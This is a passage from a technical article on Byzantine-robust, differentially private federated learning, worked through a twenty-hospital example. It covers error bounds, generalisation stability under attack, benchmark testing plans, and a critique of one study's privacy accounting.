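The Byzantine clients could be the f clients with −1, or f of the clients with +1. Client 1 is honest in both cases, and the algorithm has to be accurate in both, so it can't simply follow the majority. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's squared error on client 1's average is at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times its error on the honest group. A private estimate of one client's average must have a squared error at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/(ε²m²). Multiplying this lower bound by (f + 1)/(n − f) gives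 the middle term. The dimension d doesn't appear because the construction uses records whose coordinates are all equal.

### Conditions of the lower bound

The limit applies only if the server is curious and the clients share no secret randomness. When clients do share secret randomness, Allouah and colleagues do not establish the best possible error or whether CafCor reaches it.

The theorem also requires a small privacy budget, with ε ≤ 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))), which is 0.013 for the twenty hospitals, and δ below about 0.0000006. The hospitals' budget of ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 is far outside this range. According to Allouah and colleagues, these conditions come from the proof technique, and an older technique avoids them but gives a slightly weaker bound. Applying the formula at ε = 2 is therefore an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because the known algorithms scale the same way there.

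Two other conditions undermine the middle term. The theorem allows the clients' data to differ by G ≥ 1, in units where records have length about 1. The robustness term is then at least f/n, which exceeds the middle term whenever mε is above 1, as it is in any useful system. The theorem also covers only algorithms whose error is at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), or 0.003 for the hospitals, but the proof of the robustness term shows that no algorithm can have an error below 0.021 at G = 1. These two requirements conflict for every f ≥ 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't establish that requiring privacy and robustness together adds any further error. The other two terms have separate proofs.

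### The matching upper bound

The error left after many rounds of Safe-DSHB with SMEA has the same three terms as the lower bound, except that the first two carry an extra factor of ln(1/δ). Allouah and colleagues believe this factor belongs in the lower bound too. The match requires n to be at least (2 + η)f for some fixed η > 0, so it does not cover federations where the Byzantine share approaches one half. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, and Allouah and colleagues leave matching bounds for other losses open.

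The joint term is smaller than the privacy term whenever d exceeds f, as it does for nearly every model. The median and geometric median are exceptions, because an extra factor of d makes their joint term f times the privacy term.

The next table evaluates the formula, without constants or logarithms, for n = 20, f = 4, ε = 2 and G = 0.1. Each row changes one setting of the hospital example.

| Case | Privacy | Joint | Robustness |
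|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty hospitals, d = 10,000 and m = 10,000 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000000005 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 records per hospital | 0.00013 | 0.00000005 | 0.002 |
| 25.6 million parameters (ResNet-50) | 0.0032 | 0.0000000005 | 0.002 |
| Client-level privacy (m = 1 in the formula) | 125 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the first row, differences between the hospitals account for almost all of the error. The privacy term would match the robustness term only if G were as low as 0.0025. Once each hospital has more than a few hundred records, or about 850 with the factor ln(1/δ) included, collecting more records or accepting a larger ε barely lowers the limit.

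Client-level privacy is not achievable, because a model that has learned nothing has an excess loss of about 0.5 in this example, far below 125. The formula does not rule out ResNet-50, but it can only show what is impossible. The bound on the deviation in a single round was about 8 for that model, so no known guarantee covers it.

### Why Byzantine clients look cheap in this formula

Raising f from 4 to 8 quadrupled the bound on the deviation in the single-round calculations, but in the formula it only doubles a term 2,500 times smaller than the privacy term.

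Part of the difference comes from the number of rounds. The lower bound treats the algorithm as a black box with no limit on the number of rounds. SMEA reaches the same rate only in the limit of long training with momentum, whereas the deviation of 0.17 applies to one round of a 100-round run without momentum.

The formula also puts most of the interaction between noise and attackers in the privacy term, when it belongs in the joint term. Noise adds about σ_DP²(1 + d/(n − f)) to the spread of the honest updates, and the aggregation rule multiplies this by κ, which is of order f/n. The 1 in the brackets produces the joint term. The d/(n − f) part is 625 times as large for the hospitals, but its contribution is at most a constant times the privacy term, so the order notation absorbs it into that term.

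The constants grow quickly as f approaches n/2. The next table compares the joint effect with the privacy term, first by the formula and then by the convergence bound for Safe-DSHB, using the random-matrix estimate of the noise. The last column gives the robustness limit fG²/(16(n − 2f)).

| Byzantine hospitals f | Joint ÷ privacy, by the formula | Joint ÷ privacy, with constants | Robustness limit |
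|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.003 G² |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 8 | 0.021 G² |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 23 | 0.047 G² |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 100 | 0.13 G² |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 420 | 0.28 G² |

The third column comes from an upper bound, so actual attacks may do less harm. The last column is a proven minimum for any algorithm, and it rises thirteenfold between f = 4 and f = 9, while f/n only doubles. For planning, it is safer to assume that attackers multiply the accuracy loss from privacy by a factor that depends on f/n than to treat the joint loss as negligible.

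### From training records to new patients

These limits concern the loss on the honest hospitals' own records, but the model has to work on new patients. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Uniform stability, a common way to bound this gap, measures how much the expected loss on any example can change if one training record changes. If the change is never more than s, the gap is at most s, because a model that hardly depends on a record performs about as well on it as on an unseen one.

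Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed stability under robust aggregation without privacy noise. For a convex loss with gradients of length at most C, they prove that the stability is at most

2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + √κ)

The first entry in the brackets is the ordinary influence of one record, which for the hospitals is 1/160,000, or about 0.000006. The second entry is due to Byzantine clients and is 1.33 for SMEA with f = 4. It would be at least 0.58 for any rule, because no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). These are worst-case figures, and real gaps are usually far smaller.

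A one-parameter example shows how a single record can matter so much. Among nine clients, three honest ones send C, three honest ones send −C, and three Byzantine ones send 2C. The six honest values have variance C². Together, the three Byzantine values and the three values of C have variance C²/4, so SMEA picks them and outputs their mean, 1.5C, although the honest mean is 0.

Now one record changes, and one honest client's update falls slightly below C. The Byzantine clients see this and send an enormous value instead. SMEA discards their values and outputs almost exactly 0. That one record determines whether the model moves by 1.5γC in every round or hardly at all.

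Clients that only poison their data can't react in this way, because they choose false records before training and then follow the protocol. Boudou and colleagues show that poisoning worsens stability by a term of order f/(n − f), which is 0.25 for the hospitals. For Byzantine clients the term can be as large as order √(f/(n − f)), or 0.5. They prove that Byzantine clients can cause this much instability only if f is at least n/3, which means at least seven of the twenty hospitals.

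### How noise affects the gap

Privacy noise makes it harder for attackers to detect a changed record, but it also gives them more room to push the model. Boudou and colleagues analysed the combined effect in July 2026 for training with local noise and without momentum. The attack on SMEA that they constructed has two phases:

1. For part of the run, the Byzantine clients send harmless updates and record the messages of one honest client. They know all of its records but one, which is the usual worst case in differential privacy. They average the messages and test whether the last record is present.
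2. For the rest of the run, they push the model one way if the test is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. They make the push as large as SMEA will accept, and noisier honest updates allow a larger push.

The instability is at least the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the effect of the push. With weak privacy, that probability stays above some constant while the push grows in proportion to σ_DP, so more noise widens the generalisation gap. With strong privacy, the probability falls as 1/σ_DP, which offsets the larger push. The push can't keep growing, because the analysis assumes a bounded loss, so the gap eventually shrinks towards zero.

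The transition occurs at a noise scale of the order of

C√T/m

Over T rounds, one record shifts the sum of a client's messages by up to TC/m, and the noise in that sum has standard deviation √T · σ_DP. The two are equal when σ_DP = C√T/m, and at that noise level the record becomes hard to detect.

For the hospitals, this threshold is 0.001, which corresponds to an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.00001. Their noise scale of 0.0048 is almost five times as large. If the attackers use half of the 100 rounds for the test, it is positive only about 6 percentage points more often when the record is present than when it is absent. With noise at the threshold, the difference would be 28 points.

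The proof that the gap shrinks under strong privacy uses the fact that, if the loss is bounded, the stability of any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm is at most the maximum loss times (e^ε − 1 + δ). At ε = 2 this factor is about 6.4, which is useless because the gap can't exceed the maximum loss anyway. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.69. The hospitals' budget therefore falls between the two regimes, where the attack has lost most of its power but no theorem guarantees that more noise would help.

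### What the experiments found

Boudou and colleagues tested the prediction with seven clients that held 200 records each. In most runs, one client was Byzantine, and in every round it searched for the most damaging vector that would still get past SMEA. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic data and MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Because single runs varied widely, they averaged over many datasets and random seeds.

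On the synthetic data and MNIST, the gap in the loss first grew roughly linearly with the noise and then shrank, as predicted. On CIFAR-10, which the theory does not cover, the pattern was similar but harder to interpret. The attack did not test for a record, so the experiments support the predicted shape of the curve more than the explanation for it.

The table below gives the accuracy figures, with the noise level as a multiple of 2C√(2T)/m and the total ε computed from the exact condition at δ = 0.00001.

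| Noise level | ε | MNIST, training / test accuracy | CIFAR-10, training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 39 | 82.8% / 80.1% | 34.5% / 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 79.9% / 77.1% | 32.2% / 27.3% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 72.6% / 70.0% | 30.1% / 26.7% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 54.9% / 52.7% | 18.9% / 17.8% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 31.2% / 30.0% | 11.1% / 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 14.5% / 14.1% | 10.1% / 10.1% |

On MNIST, the generalisation gap in accuracy stays between 2 and 3 percentage points down to ε = 1.4. It closes only as the model stops working and its accuracy approaches the 10% expected from guessing. A narrow gap under heavy noise is therefore not a sign of success, and a federation should never add noise to improve generalisation.

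Increasing the number of Byzantine clients had a much larger effect. On the synthetic data with three of seven clients Byzantine, test accuracy was 0.5% at the lowest noise level, far below chance. More noise raised it to 9.7%, roughly chance, because the model no longer learned anything, including what the attacker wanted.

The low accuracy at moderate ε is partly due to the small datasets. With the same ε, T and C, a client with 10,000 records would need only a fiftieth of the noise. The hospitals can therefore expect to lose less accuracy at ε = 2 than the table suggests. However, they would also use momentum, which the analysis leaves out, and Boudou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that momentum can make training less stable.

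They conclude that practical privacy budgets typically lie in the weak-privacy regime, where noise and robustness work against each other. This is clearly true for an ε of 10 or more, which is common in published experiments. It is less clear at ε = 2, but the theory predicts no benefit from noise there either.

They suggest relaxing the threat model, either with correlated noise or with cryptographic checks that limit how clients can misbehave. If a check forced each client to compute its updates from data it had fixed in advance, a Byzantine client could only poison its data. In the analysis without privacy noise, this restriction lowers the harm to generalisation from order √(f/(n − f)) to order f/(n − f).

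## Testing a configuration and recognising failure

The theory can narrow the choice of noise, f and T, but its constants are too loose to predict model accuracy. The hospitals should therefore rehearse the whole run on public or synthetic data before training on patients' records.

The rehearsal should use the same noise scale as the real run, not the same ε. If a public dataset provides only 1,000 records for each simulated hospital, noise set for ε = 2 would have a scale of 0.048, ten times what the real hospitals will add, and the test would be far too pessimistic. The testers should keep the scale at 0.0048 and also use the real values of n, d, C and T.

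### Four runs

Testing starts with four runs that share the same aggregation rule, number of rounds and starting model.

| Run | Privacy noise | Byzantine clients | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | no | the best this setup can do |
| Noise only | yes | no | the cost of privacy |
| Attack only | no | yes | the cost of the attack |
| Combined | yes | yes | accuracy in deployment |

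In the runs without an attack, all twenty hospitals follow the protocol, but the rule still allows for f = 4. A fifth run with plain averaging, no noise and no attack shows how much the rule itself reduces accuracy.

Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither noise nor an attack, 86% with noise alone, 84% with the attack alone and 70% with both. Noise alone lowers accuracy by 4 points and the attack alone by 6, but together they lower it by 20. The extra 10 points come from the interaction, because the noise hides false updates. Longer momentum or fewer rounds might recover some of that loss. If accuracy with both had been 80%, the hospitals could have dealt with noise and attacks separately.

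### Three sweeps

Sweeps show how far the chosen configuration is from failure. For the hospitals, they could look like this:

| Sweep | Values | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier | 6, 12, 24 and 48, for a total ε of 8.0, 3.6, 1.6 and 0.76 | 100 rounds, four attackers |
| Hospitals that attack | 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | the noise, and the limit f = 4 in the rule |
| Rounds T | 50, 100, 200 and 400, with noise scales of 0.0034, 0.0048, 0.0068 and 0.0096 | the total privacy budget, four attackers |

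The ε values in the first row come from the exact condition. In the last row, the momentum coefficient and learning rate should change with T, as should the noise. If the noise stays at 0.0048, longer training will look better than it is, because its ε is higher.

The second sweep goes past f = 4 to show whether one attacker too many lowers accuracy by a few points or ruins the model.

### Attacks, data splits and seeds

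One attack is not enough to rank aggregation rules. Xiang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine, under four attacks. These are the accuracies without privacy noise and without momentum on the server:

| Rule | A little is enough | Bit flipping | Mimic | Fall of empires | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 89.8% | 80.7% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 80.7% |
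| Trimmed mean | 80.7% | 67.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| Geometric median | 67.1% | 77.4% | 40.5% | 86.2% | 40.5% |
| Median | 38.9% | 68.9% | 19.3% | 68.9% | 19.3% |

A reasonable set of attacks for testing is label flipping, sign flipping, "a little is enough", "fall of empires" (also called inner product manipulation) and mimic. Judged by the lowest accuracy across attacks, the geometric median is 27 points behind the trimmed mean, but a test with only "fall of empires" would put it 13 points ahead.

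The data should also differ between clients. A common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixes are. A value of 0.5 gives clearly uneven mixes, and larger values make clients more similar. Xiang and colleagues used a harsher split, with only two of the ten classes at each client.

Testers should try at least three levels of unevenness in the clients' data, because the most uneven data is not always the hardest. On synthetic data with one Byzantine client out of seven, Boudou and colleagues measured test accuracies of 83%, 66% and 89% at three increasing levels, all at an ε of about 1.4. Changing the level also changes the learning task, so each level needs its own clean run.

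Every setting needs several random seeds. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, server momentum raised the trimmed mean's accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack from 80.7% to 83.3%. The standard deviations across four seeds were 2.6 and 5.4 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 points and could be chance. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 4 points, differences below about 5 points are inconclusive.

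For the hospitals, the three sweeps contain 11 distinct settings. Testing each one with five attacks, three data splits and five seeds requires at most 825 runs, or about 30 hours of computing if SMEA takes a second per round.

### Benchmark tools

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library of the same name that can run most of this plan. It includes SMEA, CAF, centred clipping and the older aggregation rules, along with the label flipping, sign flipping, "a little is enough" and "fall of empires" attacks. Adaptive versions of the last two attacks search for the strength that does the most damage to the rule under test. The library can split data unevenly, and a single settings file defines a set of experiments.

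González and colleagues compare ByzFL with Blades, a 2024 benchmark that they say is hard to extend, and with general tools such as Flower and FedML, which have no built-in Byzantine attacks. Their description of ByzFL does not mention a privacy accountant, so testers should plan to set the noise themselves. Boudou and colleagues used ByzFL for their experiments with local noise.

ByzFL also draws heatmaps of accuracy against the number of Byzantine clients and the unevenness of the data. For each cell, the library records the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack, then shows the lowest of these values as the worst case.

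Taking the lowest accuracy over attacks is sensible, but taking the highest over rounds can hide a failure. A run that peaks at 85% in round 40 and ends at 30% is recorded as 85%. A private federation may also be unable to stop at round 40, because finding the best round on private data uses some of the privacy budget. Testers should record the final accuracy as well.

### A study of the trimmed mean with client-level privacy

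In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, Srikumar Nayak tested local noise together with the trimmed mean. Nayak generated 12,000 synthetic records with 24 features to imitate fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. About 30% of the records belong to the minority class, which represents fraud cases or high-risk patients.

Twenty clients held 9,600 training records between them, split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Five were Byzantine and used sign flipping. Training ran for 60 rounds, with three passes over the local data in each. Every client clipped its whole update to length 3 and added noise with a multiplier of 0.20, which is a noise scale of 0.6. The server used a trim fraction of 0.30, so in each coordinate it dropped the six largest and six smallest values and averaged the other eight.

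The table gives the average over the last five rounds. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that are in the minority class) and recall (the share of the minority class that the model flags).

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack, no noise | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.400 |
| Averaging, attack | 0.677 | 0.030 | 1.578 |
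| Averaging, attack and noise | 0.663 | 0.024 | 1.571 |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 0.767 | 0.393 | 0.495 |
| Trimmed mean, attack and noise | 0.651 | 0.119 | 1.028 |

Under attack, averaging and the combined method both produce useless models, although Nayak emphasises that the combined method's F1 score is about four times as high. Always predicting the majority class would be 70% accurate, flagging every record would give an F1 score of 0.46, and assigning every record a 30% risk would give a loss of 0.61. The combined method does worse than each of these baselines on the same metric. The trimmed mean without noise beats the baselines for accuracy and loss.

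Nayak then varied the noise multiplier from 0 to 1.8. With little noise, the trimmed mean was clearly more accurate than averaging, but its advantage shrank as the noise rose and disappeared once the stated ε fell below about 10, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.19. The main experiment used 0.20, so the trimmed mean no longer had an accuracy advantage there.

In a third experiment, Nayak raised the Byzantine share from 0 to 35%. Below about 20%, averaging and the trimmed mean both stayed close to the clean accuracy. At 35%, accuracy under averaging had fallen to 0.32. The trimmed mean declined more slowly and broke down near its trim fraction of 30%, as expected, since the server trims only six clients from each end and a seventh Byzantine client exceeds that limit. Nayak recommends setting the trim fraction above the largest expected share of attackers.

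### What the accounting leaves out

The study computes ε as

ε ≈ (q/σ) · √(2T ln(1/δ))

where σ is the noise multiplier and q is the probability that a client takes part in a round. Nayak sets q to 1/20, which gives an ε of about 9.3 in the main experiment, with δ = 0.00001. But all twenty clients send an update in every round, so q should be 1. The formula would then give 186, and it is not valid for values that large. The exact condition gives about 900, even if removing a client changes its update by no more than C. At the highest multiplier in the sweep, 1.8, the exact ε is still about 27.

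With all clients taking part, each would need about twenty times as much noise to reach an ε of about 9. The sweep suggests that the trimmed mean would have no advantage over averaging at that noise level.

The accounting also ignores the sensitivity of the trimmed mean, which Nayak lists as future work. This doesn't matter with local noise, but it would if a trusted server added the noise. One client could then move the trimmed mean by up to 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 and the plain average by only 0.3, so the trimmed mean would need 2.5 times as much noise.

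Xiang and colleagues include this sensitivity in their accounting for a trusted server. With 1,000 clients, their bound is 0.0045C, close to the 0.004C from the formula 2C/(n − 2f).

### What one simulation can show

Noise lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack from 0.767 to 0.651. Nayak did not test noise without an attack, so we can't tell how much of that drop would have happened with honest clients. The study also reports no repeated runs, so the 0.012 difference between averaging and the trimmed mean under noise could be chance.

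The experiments support the general pattern that noise reduces the benefit of a robust aggregation rule. But they used one synthetic dataset and one attack that does not adapt to the rule, so a bank or hospital cannot use the results to predict the noise level or share of Byzantine clients at which its own model would fail.

### Other joint tests

Xiang and colleagues repeated their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests with client-level privacy and central noise, for 800 rounds at several privacy budgets. Of the rules tested, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy, and the trimmed mean did best. This fits the sensitivity calculations, since the median and geometric median need far more central noise.

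Even with 1,000 clients, the paper's formula gives its network of about 26,000 parameters a noise vector with a length of about 175/ε times the clipping threshold in each round, before server momentum. At ε = 10, the noise is 17 times as long as the longest possible update. Training can work only because the noise partly cancels over hundreds of rounds.

*Giskard* finds the median by repeated counting, without a central server. Each client reports, under encryption, whether its value is below a proposed midpoint, and the system publishes only the total, with noise added. One client changes a count by at most 1, so this method avoids the median's high sensitivity. In a test with 11,850 clients, 24% of them Byzantine, accuracy under the "fall of empires" attack at ε = 100 was 63.1% with noise added after aggregation, compared with 16.0% and 10% with noise added before it. However, an ε of 100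 gives no meaningful privacy.

*FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) combines local noise and client momentum with compressed updates. A random projection shortens each update while nearly preserving the distances between updates, so a robust rule still works on the compressed versions. This reduces traffic but not noise, because clients add the noise before compressing. In tests with the trimmed mean under six attacks, the model kept its accuracy at an ε of 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST, but only at an ε above 300 on CIFAR-10.

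The harder image task needed a privacy budget far too loose to be useful. Good results on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST may not carry over to a federation with a larger model.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table lists common signs of failure and how to find their cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops without any attack | too much noise, too low a clipping threshold, or a rule that discards honest clients with unusual data | replace the rule with plain averaging, then remove the noise but keep the clipping | exact accounting, fewer rounds or more records; a higher C; a lower f or a different rule |
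| Loss falls, then rises late in training | the gradient has shrunk below the noise or the attackers' push | see whether the loss also rises in the noise-only and attack-only runs | a learning rate that falls over time, longer momentum, or fewer rounds with the noise recalculated |
| Accuracy collapses at one value of f | more attackers than the rule allows for, or a robustness coefficient κ that has become too large | repeat the sweep without noise | a higher limit f if n is large enough; otherwise a better rule or stricter admission of clients |
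| Results vary widely between seeds | a configuration close to breakdown, or a few clients whose data matter a lot | fix the data split and vary the noise, then do the reverse | less noise or longer momentum; more clients with similar data |
| Accuracy equals the share of the largest class | the model has learned nothing | compute the F1 score or the accuracy for each class | treat the run as a failure |
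| Accuracy hardly changes as ε falls | an error in the code that sets or adds the noise | give a client zero gradients and measure the standard deviation of what it sends | correct the code and repeat all runs |

Nayak's combined method shows the second symptom. Its accuracy at first followed that of the noise-free trimmed mean, then drifted down to about 0.65. Xiang and colleagues avoid a similar decline with server momentum, where the server mixes its previous noisy aggregate into every client's update before applying the aggregation rule. Without momentum, accuracy fell by more than 30% in the worst cases.

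With the trimmed mean, the benefit of mixing probably comes from averaging the aggregate over many rounds. The explanation given, that mixing draws the updates closer together and so makes attackers easier to exclude, can't hold for this rule. Mixing shifts and shrinks all the updates equally, so the trimmed mean discards the same ones as before.

The tests by Boudou and colleagues with seven clients show the third symptom. At the lowest noise level, test accuracy on synthetic data was 59% with one Byzantine client, 11% with two and 0.5% with three. SMEA's κ for the same three cases is 0.96, 4.4 and 48. Accuracy collapsed even at the lowest noise level, so a larger privacy budget would not have prevented it.

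### What to report

A reported ε is useful only if readers can recompute it. They need the noise multiplier, the number of rounds, the share of clients or records that take part in each round, and the definition of neighbouring datasets. With this information, a reader can find the error in Nayak's ε in a few minutes.

Reports should also state both the f that the rule is set to tolerate and the number of clients that attacked in the tests. Testing a rule set for f = 4 against one attacker does not show that it can withstand four. The next table compares what the hospitals would report with what Nayak's study provides.

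| Item | Twenty hospitals | Nayak's study |
|---|---|---|
| Total ε and δ | 2 and 0.00001 | about 9 by its own formula, about 900 by the exact condition; 0.00001 |
| Privacy level | record, by replacement | client |
| Noise placement and trust | local, no trust in the server | local, no trust in the server |
| Noise multiplier and clipping threshold | 24, with C = 1 for each record's gradient | 0.20, with C = 3 for each client's update |
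| Participation | all clients and all records in every round | all clients in every round, but the accounting assumes one in twenty |
| Rounds T | 100 | 60 |
| Clients and records per client | 20 and 10,000 | 20 and 480 on average |
| Model parameters d | 10,000 | not stated |
| Rule and f assumed | SMEA, f = 4 | trimmed mean, six values trimmed from each end |
| f tested | 0 to 6 | 5 in the main test, 0 to 7 in the sweep |
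| Attacks | five, including the adaptive versions | sign flipping |
| Seeds | five per setting, with mean, spread and lowest result | not stated |
| Tuning | on public data only | not stated |
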